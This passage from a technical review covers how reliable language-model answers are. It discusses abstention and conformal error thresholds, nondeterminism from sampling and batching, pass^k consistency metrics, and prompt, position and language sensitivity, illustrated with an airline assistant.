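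Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time it is asked, are also harder for probes to detect, but probes still catch some of them. Tan and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another. The AUROC was 0.86 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. They then had a second model read the same question and answer, trained a probe on its activations, and combined that probe's score with the first one's. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.79 to 0.88. The method works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer.

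*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses only the activations of a separate observer model instead of the first model's. An airline could therefore use such a probe to check a hosted model's answers against the airline's documents. However, each probe works with only one observer, so changing the observer requires training a new probe.

Probes can also directly control whether a model abstains. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the commit-abstain circuit, and its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' default decisions.

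### Setting a threshold that limits errors

All these methods produce a score, and someone still has to decide how low a score must be for the system to decline to answer. Conformal methods set this threshold using calibration questions with known answers, so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit, α.

Suppose there are n calibration questions. For each possible threshold τ, let W(τ) be the number of questions on which the system's confidence reaches τ but its answer is wrong. Choose the lowest τ for which

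(W(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold must leave no more than 49 wrong answers. Counting the next customer's question as a wrong answer in advance brings the total to at most 50 out of 1,000. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%. A poor confidence score makes the system decline more questions, but the 5% limit still holds.

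A 2024 paper by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applies conformal methods to abstention. Conformal factuality extends the idea to long answers by scoring every claim and deleting those below a threshold. To set the threshold, developers find the lowest one that would delete all the false claims in each calibration answer. With 99 calibration answers, using the 90th smallest of these thresholds will remove every false claim from a new answer at least 90% of the time, though it may also remove many true claims.

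The guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 100 questions in 1,000, it can get half of them wrong and stay within 5%. The guarantee is also an average, so the error rate on unusual questions can be much higher.

Most importantly, new questions must resemble the calibration questions. If the airline calibrates its assistant in January and changes its refund rules in March, the January guarantee no longer holds. Detector thresholds can be sensitive to much smaller changes. *Grounding Probes* reports that its default threshold was off on the original data and further off on new data.

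### How sure is sure enough?

A limit of 5% is arbitrary unless it reflects what errors cost. Kalai and colleagues start from the cost instead, extending the one-point penalty for a wrong answer to a penalty of any size, L. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q)L

This is positive only if q > L/(1 + L). The last column below shows the expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

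| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if more likely right than | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 |

The same answer is worth giving in the first two cases but not in the third. Suppose a correct automatic reply saves an airline a $5 phone call, and a wrong one costs it $45 in compensation and staff time. Then L is 9, and the assistant should pass the customer to a person unless its answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

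The rule requires a calibrated probability, so a detector that only ranks answers by how likely they are to be right is not enough. For instance, a semantic entropy of 0.90 does not show whether an answer meets a 75% threshold. The airline would first have to check how often answers with that score are right.

The penalty also determines whether a method of abstaining is worth using. Şenol's gate withheld about two right answers for each wrong one, so it improves the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about two points.

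### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues used this scoring to test whether evaluations discourage a simple remedy for hallucination. In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models. In the remedy, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The test used both a closed rubric, where the question omits the scoring rule, and an open rubric, where the question includes it. For example, an open-rubric question may include the rule that abstaining earns 50% of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors. Each table cell gives the average score without the remedy and then with it.

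| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty of 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows plain accuracy, which the remedy lowers for every model. A developer who looked only at that column would reject the remedy. With a penalty of 1, the remedy raises every score.

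Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, this fell from 44% to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The remedy therefore prevented 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 right ones. This is a far better ratio than Şenol's gate achieved, although GPT-5 also had many more errors to prevent. The remaining 14% presumably include errors that GPT-5 makes every time, because two matching answers pass the check even if they are wrong.

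When the question stated the scoring, the remedy helped every model at every penalty. With no penalty, it helped for a different reason. The instructions then forbid abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree. The gains without a penalty are only one or two points, but they are statistically significant.

Even without the remedy, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so declining every question would have scored higher. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, because the models had been told the penalty for an error.

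Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. Good results with an open rubric therefore do not show that a model will judge for itself how cautious to be. The penalty also depends on the situation. In their example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. But the airline writes its assistant's instructions, so it could state the penalty there once for all its customers.

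### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also build a penalty for wrong answers into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers to each question and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned r, a value that varied between runs.

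Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if q − (1 − q) > r, so q must exceed (1 + r)/2. With r = 0.3, the model should answer only when it is more than 65% likely to be right. With r = −0.5, the threshold is 25%, which is the accuracy of random guessing on a question with four options.

The table shows results for Qwen-3-4B, a small model, on questions from medical entrance exams.

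| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, must answer | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| None, may abstain | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| r = −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| r = 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The highest reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds, but right answers also fell by almost 20 percentage points. The model would therefore probably have answered nearly half of the questions it declined correctly. The net score rises only from 35 to about 38 points per 100 questions with a one-point penalty for errors, but from −30 to 17 with a three-point penalty.

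Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, but the fall in wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3% is too large for chance to explain.

The reward for abstaining, r, is also hard to set. Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model, abstained on 7% of the questions with r = −0.25, 78% with r = 0 and all of them with r = 0.3. A model that is right less than half the time loses points by answering everything, and it can safely earn a reward by saying "I don't know" without learning which questions it can answer.

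On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite at first produced "I don't know" so rarely that reinforcement learning had almost no examples to reward, and after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong, while the version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. Abstention training thus lost 31 right answers per 100 problems and prevented 8 wrong ones, which would be worthwhile only if almost four points were deducted for a wrong answer for every point given for a right one.

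### Comparing methods fairly

Almost any method can reduce false statements by declining more questions, so a lower error count alone is weak evidence that a method detects uncertainty well. A risk-coverage curve plots the share of answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of questions the system answers (coverage). Evaluators draw it by ranking the answers by confidence, withdrawing the least confident ones step by step, and recalculating the risk each time. If a method's confidence scores are no better than random, the curve is flat.

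Take two imaginary detectors applied to the same 100 answers, 30 of them wrong.

| Questions answered | Wrong with detector A | Risk | Wrong with detector B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 30 | 30% |
| 80 | 16 | 20% | 20 | 25% |
| 60 | 6 | 10% | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

Detector A is better at high coverage. With a three-point penalty, its best score is 36 (54 right answers minus 3 points for each of 6 errors), while B's best is 24. But A's 20 most confident answers include two errors, while B's include none. With a nine-point penalty, A cannot score above 0 at any of these coverage levels, while B scores 20 by answering only 20 questions. AUROC summarises the whole ranking in one number, so it cannot be used on its own to choose the detector that suits a particular penalty.

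Real curves also cross. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. Until about 20% of the claims had been rejected, semantic entropy left a more accurate set than asking the model whether each claim was true. Beyond that, asking the model was slightly better.

The abstention experiments above give only one or a few points each, on different questions:

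| Method | Coverage and risk before | Coverage and risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching answers, GPT-5 (Kalai and colleagues) | 93%, 47% | 56%, 25% |
| Confidence gate, average of 11 models (Şenol) | 100%, 13% | 88%, 10% |
| Reinforcement learning with r = 0.3, Qwen-3-4B (Jha and colleagues) | 100%, 33% | 58%, 18% |

GPT-5's risk fell the most, but it also started highest and was measured on questions chosen to be difficult. A fair comparison would apply all three methods to the same model and questions, then compare their risk at equal coverage and the computation they use. The first two methods need three calls to the model for every question, while reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none when the model answers.

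## Why the same question gets different answers

Two customers can send an airline's assistant the same message and get different decisions. Part of this inconsistency is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random. The rest comes from rounding errors, requests that reach different models or servers, and tools whose results change.

### Random choices and seeds

The decoder samples a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy refund case, the assistant has four possible first actions. At a temperature of 1, it looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates the case if the number is between 0.637 and 0.839. The chance that two runs start with the same action is the sum of the squares of the four probabilities, or 47%. At a temperature of 0.5, that chance is 76%.

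The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so fixing the seed removes the variation due to sampling, as long as the token probabilities stay the same. A temperature of zero also removes this variation, because the decoder then draws no random number.

Neither setting guarantees identical output. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to GPT-4o-mini 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct responses by the number of runs. The average was 0.99 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.24 at zero. A model that always gave the same response would score 0.03 to 0.05. These results are weak evidence that the answers differed in substance, because they come from a small, older model and the measure counts any change of wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect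 Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of responses from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds and still found occasional differences.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A model computes its token scores by adding up long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds as it goes. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

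Real computers keep more digits in most calculations, but the problem remains. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that higher precision reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

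Most rounding differences don't change the output. But if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores highest, and the text diverges from there. Rounding can also change the output when the decoder samples, even with the same seed. If the random number is very close to 0.637, a slight shift in the probabilities turns "look up the order" into "escalate the case".

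He traces the variation to batching. A common explanation for the changing order is that the many cores in a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when he tested this by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which is usually larger when the server is busier. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, one core can add all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each request's numbers among several cores and then adds the subtotals. This changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how the sums are rounded. A customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server,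 even though none of their text is used to compute it.

Other shortcuts can have the same effect. *Vosti* (2026) lists splitting a long prompt into parts, reusing stored calculations for text the server has already processed, and computing several possible next tokens at once.

### One thousand requests, 80 answers

He measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

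He then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 responses were identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a later version that had one improved kernel.

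Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so the experiment does not show how often batching changes an answer's meaning. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B 1,319 school mathematics problems at a temperature of zero and three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed the changes. With Llama-3.1-70B, the final answer changed on 16 problems.

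### What serving software offers in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now offer deterministic output as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode that the operator turns on with one setting. The mode works on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers have tested it on several dozen models. With a fixed seed, it also makes output repeatable at temperatures above zero. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode.

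Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a model vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. Xin and colleagues found a similar slowdown, 39% to 49%, for a small model on one GPU. But with larger models on four GPUs, each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as with standard settings, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The largest slowdowns occurred on servers that were receiving requests faster than they could answer them.

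Making one request deterministic can slow down all the others on the same server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), making one of 11 simultaneous requests deterministic cut the number of tokens the server generated per second by 56%.

Researchers have found cheaper approaches:

- *LLM-42* generates text with the fast kernels, rechecks it with a fixed order of addition, and regenerates any part that differs.
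- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size, so that the fast kernels always divide up the work in the same way. It processed 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant kernels in the same time.
- Detent, the system by Xin and colleagues, keeps fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one the server uses. After tuning for each workload, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard settings.

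Even with Detent, output is repeatable only on the same hardware, software and settings. An airline that runs its own model can adopt such a system, but one that uses a hosted model depends on what the provider offers.

Developers have another reason to want determinism. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the model, and rounding makes the two sets of probabilities differ slightly. In a training recipe known to be unstable, Xin and colleagues saw a small model's average reward fall from 0.73 to 0.44 with standard software. When the two programs' calculations matched exactly, the reward rose to 0.84.

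### Different models and changing tools

Even with deterministic kernels, identical requests can get different answers if they reach different models. A provider may choose the model based on the request's difficulty, the load on its servers or a safety filter. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 answers questions that the Fable models' filters block. Answers may also differ between companies that host the same openly available model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites performance differences between such hosts, which may come from their prompt templates or from compressing the model's weights.

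Many large models also route each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can change which experts process a token, which affects the token's scores much more than the rounding difference itself.

An agent's answers can also vary because its tools return different results, not because of the model. The last seat on a flight may be available on Monday morning and gone an hour later, and a web search may return different pages. The assistant should give a different answer when the seat is gone, so this isn't a failure. To measure the assistant's own inconsistency, the airline has to restore its test database to the same state before every run.

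### One altered step in an agent

Small differences matter more in agents because each action determines what the model reads next. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of choosing a different action than it did on its previous run. Over 30 steps, the chance of at least one different choice is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models, each with two agent programs and at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times on each problem. Repeated runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

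In one example at a temperature of zero, a model had to add a method to a class called Paginator. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

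Across full runs of the benchmark, the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the range. A reported improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent.

### Two systems that are right half the time

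Suppose one system always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both are 50% accurate, but they differ in pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does.

| System | Accuracy | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half of its tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
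| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 6% | 94% |

For the second system, pass^4 is 0.5^4, or 6.25%, and pass@4 is 1 − 0.5^4.

To estimate these measures, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. For one task, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k successful ones, which is zero if c is less than k. The tester then averages over all tasks. If an assistant succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts at a refund, the estimate of pass^4 is C(8, 4) / C(10, 4) = 70/210, or 33%. The simpler calculation, 0.8^4, gives 41%, but it overestimates the true value on average. Estimated pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the ten runs include at least two successes.

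Average accuracy alone does not determine pass^k. If the average is p, pass^k can be as high as p, when the system either always succeeds or always fails on each task, or as low as p^k, when it is equally likely to succeed on every task.

Which measure matters depends on whether something can recognise a success. A programmer can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes the tests, so pass@5 is relevant. A customer who asks for a refund gets one attempt, and an airline that handles the same request every day needs a high pass^k. (Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure of consistency, which separates it from accuracy.)

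### Repeated success in customer service

The τ-bench family of benchmarks popularized pass^k. In these tests, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policies and changes records in a database. The last column below shows what pass^k would be if the agent were equally likely to succeed at every task.

| Test | Model | pass^1 | pass^k | If all tasks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
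| τ-bench, retail (2024) | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (k = 8) | 2% |
| τ²-bench, retail | LOGIGEN-32B | 81.6% | 56.1% (k = 4) | 44% |
| τ-Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| τ-Banking, later update | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2% |

The first row, from *Beyond pass@1* (2026), is now out of date. The second is for a research model from *LOGIGEN* (2026). *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced τ-Banking to test agents that have to search a large collection of documents as well as take actions. Its tasks require information from an average of 18.6 documents each, which the agent has to find among 698. Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the first attempt at the older tests, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

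Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-Banking rose by about half and pass^4 more than doubled, so consistency improved faster than accuracy. Newer models score even higher on a single attempt. Artificial Analysis ranks Qwen3.8 Max first on a version called τ³-Banking, with 51.3%, but doesn't report its pass^4, which could be anywhere from 7% to 51% given that accuracy.

For newer models, the best evidence on repeated success comes from a similar benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. The last column is calculated from the other two.

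| Model | Average accuracy | Tasks solved all 20 times (pass^20) | Average accuracy on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are almost equally accurate, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was nearly three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. An airline could let it handle those tasks alone and send the others to staff. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many more tasks, so the airline could safely leave fewer to it.

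Some of this inconsistency may come from the test, because a language model plays the customer and its replies can differ between runs. But every attempt starts from the same database, so changes in the records cannot explain the failures.

### Voting on an answer

Majority voting takes advantage of variation by having the system answer a question several times and return the most common answer. The table shows how often the majority is right on a yes-or-no question if the attempts are independent.

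| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

Voting makes the system more consistent unless the possible answers to a question are equally likely, but it makes the system wrong more often on questions the model usually gets wrong. If a question has many possible answers, however, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are spread across the others.

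Eleven votes also cost about eleven times as much as one answer. An agent that issues refunds has to vote on each proposed action before carrying it out, or make its attempts in a copy of the database, so that it doesn't issue the same refund eleven times.

### Repeatable errors

Turning off randomness can reduce accuracy. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of problems at temperature 1 and 20% at temperature 0 with one agent program, and 34% and 19% with the other. Another model, Devstral-2, performed about the same at both temperatures.

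Fixed seeds and deterministic kernels guarantee the same output only for exactly the same input. Two customers' requests usually differ in a name, a date or the earlier conversation, and any such difference can change the answer.

Determinism does not correct wrong answers either. When Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 mathematics problems in SGLang's deterministic mode, Qwen3-30B gave the same text at every level of load. It got 84 problems wrong each time, about as many as with standard settings. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar case without deterministic software, in which one model working as an agent scored 0.10 on an expense claim in all three runs.

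Repeatable output can also make a guess look like knowledge. If the assistant assigns nearly equal probability to refund windows of 60 and 90 days, a deterministic server at a temperature of zero may still return 90 every time. Methods such as semantic entropy can detect the guess only if the tester raises the temperature and samples with different seeds.

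## Why equivalent questions get different answers

If one customer writes "Can I get my money back?" and another writes "Is this ticket refundable?", even a deterministic server may answer them differently. Inputs that differ in form but not in meaning make up an equivalence class, and a system with no prompt sensitivity would give all of them the same answer.

### Two measures of prompt sensitivity

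Agreement is the share of pairs of versions that get the same answer. If a question has m versions and n_a of them get answer a, then:

agreement = Σ_a C(n_a, 2) / C(m, 2)

Spread is the accuracy of the best version minus the accuracy of the worst, measured over a whole test.

Suppose an airline writes ten yes-or-no questions about its rules and words each one in five styles, from formal to text message. One assistant gets the same two questions wrong in every style, while another gets a different two wrong in each style.

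| Errors | Accuracy in each style | Spread | Agreement | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two every time | 80% | 0 | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| A different two each time | 80% | 0 | 60% | 10 of 10 |

With the second assistant, each question gets four right answers and one wrong one, so 6 of its 10 pairs agree. Accuracy and spread give no hint of this. A majority vote over the five styles would correct all of the second assistant's errors and none of the first's, at five times the cost. (Real errors overlap more than these do, so real gains would be smaller.)

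*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a case close to the second pattern, in which a medical model answered 78.7% of a set of X-ray questions correctly, although rewording changed 74% of its predictions.

Counts of questions with a changed answer need careful interpretation because they rise with the number of versions of each question tested. For another medical model, *PSF-Med* (2026) found a changed answer on 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% of those with five, while the share of individual paraphrases that changed the answer held steady at 4.8%. Testers also have to repeat the same wording several times to measure how much of the change is ordinary run-to-run inconsistency. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that this inconsistency accounted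 for most of the instability of the OpenAI models.

### Formatting, paraphrase and the scoring dispute

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing, and the punctuation between a label and its text. It tested ten sampled layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse their order by at least two points.

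Those models are now old, and the scoring may have exaggerated the effect. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and argue that rigid scoring marks many correct answers wrong because their form is unexpected. When they scored Gemma-2 on a set of science questions by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation was half a point. Sclar and colleagues also relied mainly on option probabilities.

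The objection is stronger for average accuracy than for individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and on 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. This happened on 12% of short factual questions and 48% of a set of graduate-level science questions. One odd answer in 12 was enough for a question to count, but these are still real changes that a stable average would hide. The templates also varied only the instructions around the question, not the question itself. And an answer that a human judge would accept can still fail in use, for example when an airline's software requires "REFUND: YES" and receives a friendly paragraph.

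Paraphrases can subtly change a question's meaning, but this accounted for few of the changed predictions that *Predictive Entropy* checked. After fine-tuning had reduced the medical model's changed predictions to 114, only ten of them came from rewrites that altered the clinical question or reversed it.

When a harmless rewording changes an answer, the model was often close to a tie between two options. Rewording shifts their probabilities, as a rounding error does but by more, and can put the other option ahead. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small changes to French inputs and found that all six models lost correct answers most often where the two leading options had started with nearly equal probability. A model's uncertainty can therefore warn that its answer is sensitive to wording. When the medical model declined to answer the 20% of questions on which it was least certain,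 changed answers fell from 12.1% to 5.7% and errors from 8.6% to 3.3%.

An airline can't choose its customers' words, but it can put them into a fixed template, which removes variation in the rest of the prompt. It should pick the template by testing, and test again when it changes models, because Sclar and colleagues found that a layout's success with one model only weakly predicts its success with another. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how often a paraphrase changed the answer.

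### The order of options

The order of a menu should not affect which action an assistant picks from it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models about 14,000 four-option exam questions with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. They repeated the test on smaller samples in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the spread in percentage points, with the models' extended reasoning turned off.

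| Model | English, immediate answer | English, told to think step by step | Other languages, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

The spread is the best result minus the worst, so it is never negative, and chance alone produces a small one. Differences of about a point therefore mean little. GPT-5.2's spread of 9.2 points comes mostly from Chinese, where it was 20.8 points. The prompt can also widen the spread. Adding five solved examples before the question raised Qwen3-1.7B's spread in English from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

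Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune", though their multiple-choice evidence for this comes only from DeepSeek models. Easy questions may also make strong models look better than they are. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test, run on four commercial models, that could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, models make too few errors for a pattern to show.

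The usual remedy is to ask a four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and average each option's probabilities. A fixed preference for "A" then helps all the options equally. *Hearing the Order* (2025) reports that such averaging consistently reduces the bias but requires extra calls. *Bits or permutations?* cites work in which rotation often, but not always, improved accuracy.

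### The same question in another language

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) had eight openly available, mostly small models judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. AUROC averaged 0.046 higher in English, and was 0.116 and 0.130 higher on the two smallest models.

Learning less in the other languages can't be the only reason the models' answers differ. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives the example of a question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in Hindi, which shows it had learned the fact, but often wrongly in Hebrew. *PolyFact* (2026) cites research that locates such failures either early, when the model connects the question to concepts its languages share, or late, when it puts the answer into the right language's words.

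Names seem to cause some of the inconsistency between languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that adding the subject's English name to a question substantially improved accuracy and agreement between languages. An airline could easily try this by adding the English names of airports and fare types to questions.

### Facts in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training facts put the name first, the model could not name the person from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The model had learned which text follows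 which, and this training did not make the reverse order more likely.

The effect was milder for real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities. When they gave it the parent from each of the resulting pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The gap is much smaller in newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% correctly when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap from nine points to two. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored the link in both directions but has trouble retrieving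 it.

By contrast, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of two separate entries for each fact, one per direction, even in models whose training had fixed the reversal problem. Both findings could be true if the web states most Wikipedia facts in both orders, since the invented facts never appeared in both. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) fits this explanation, because training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in each.

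Most of the remedies therefore change the training data. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a small model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. A firm that can't retrain its model can avoid the problem more simply by retrieving the relevant document and putting it in the prompt, since models could reverse a fact well when it was stated there.

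### One request spread over several messages

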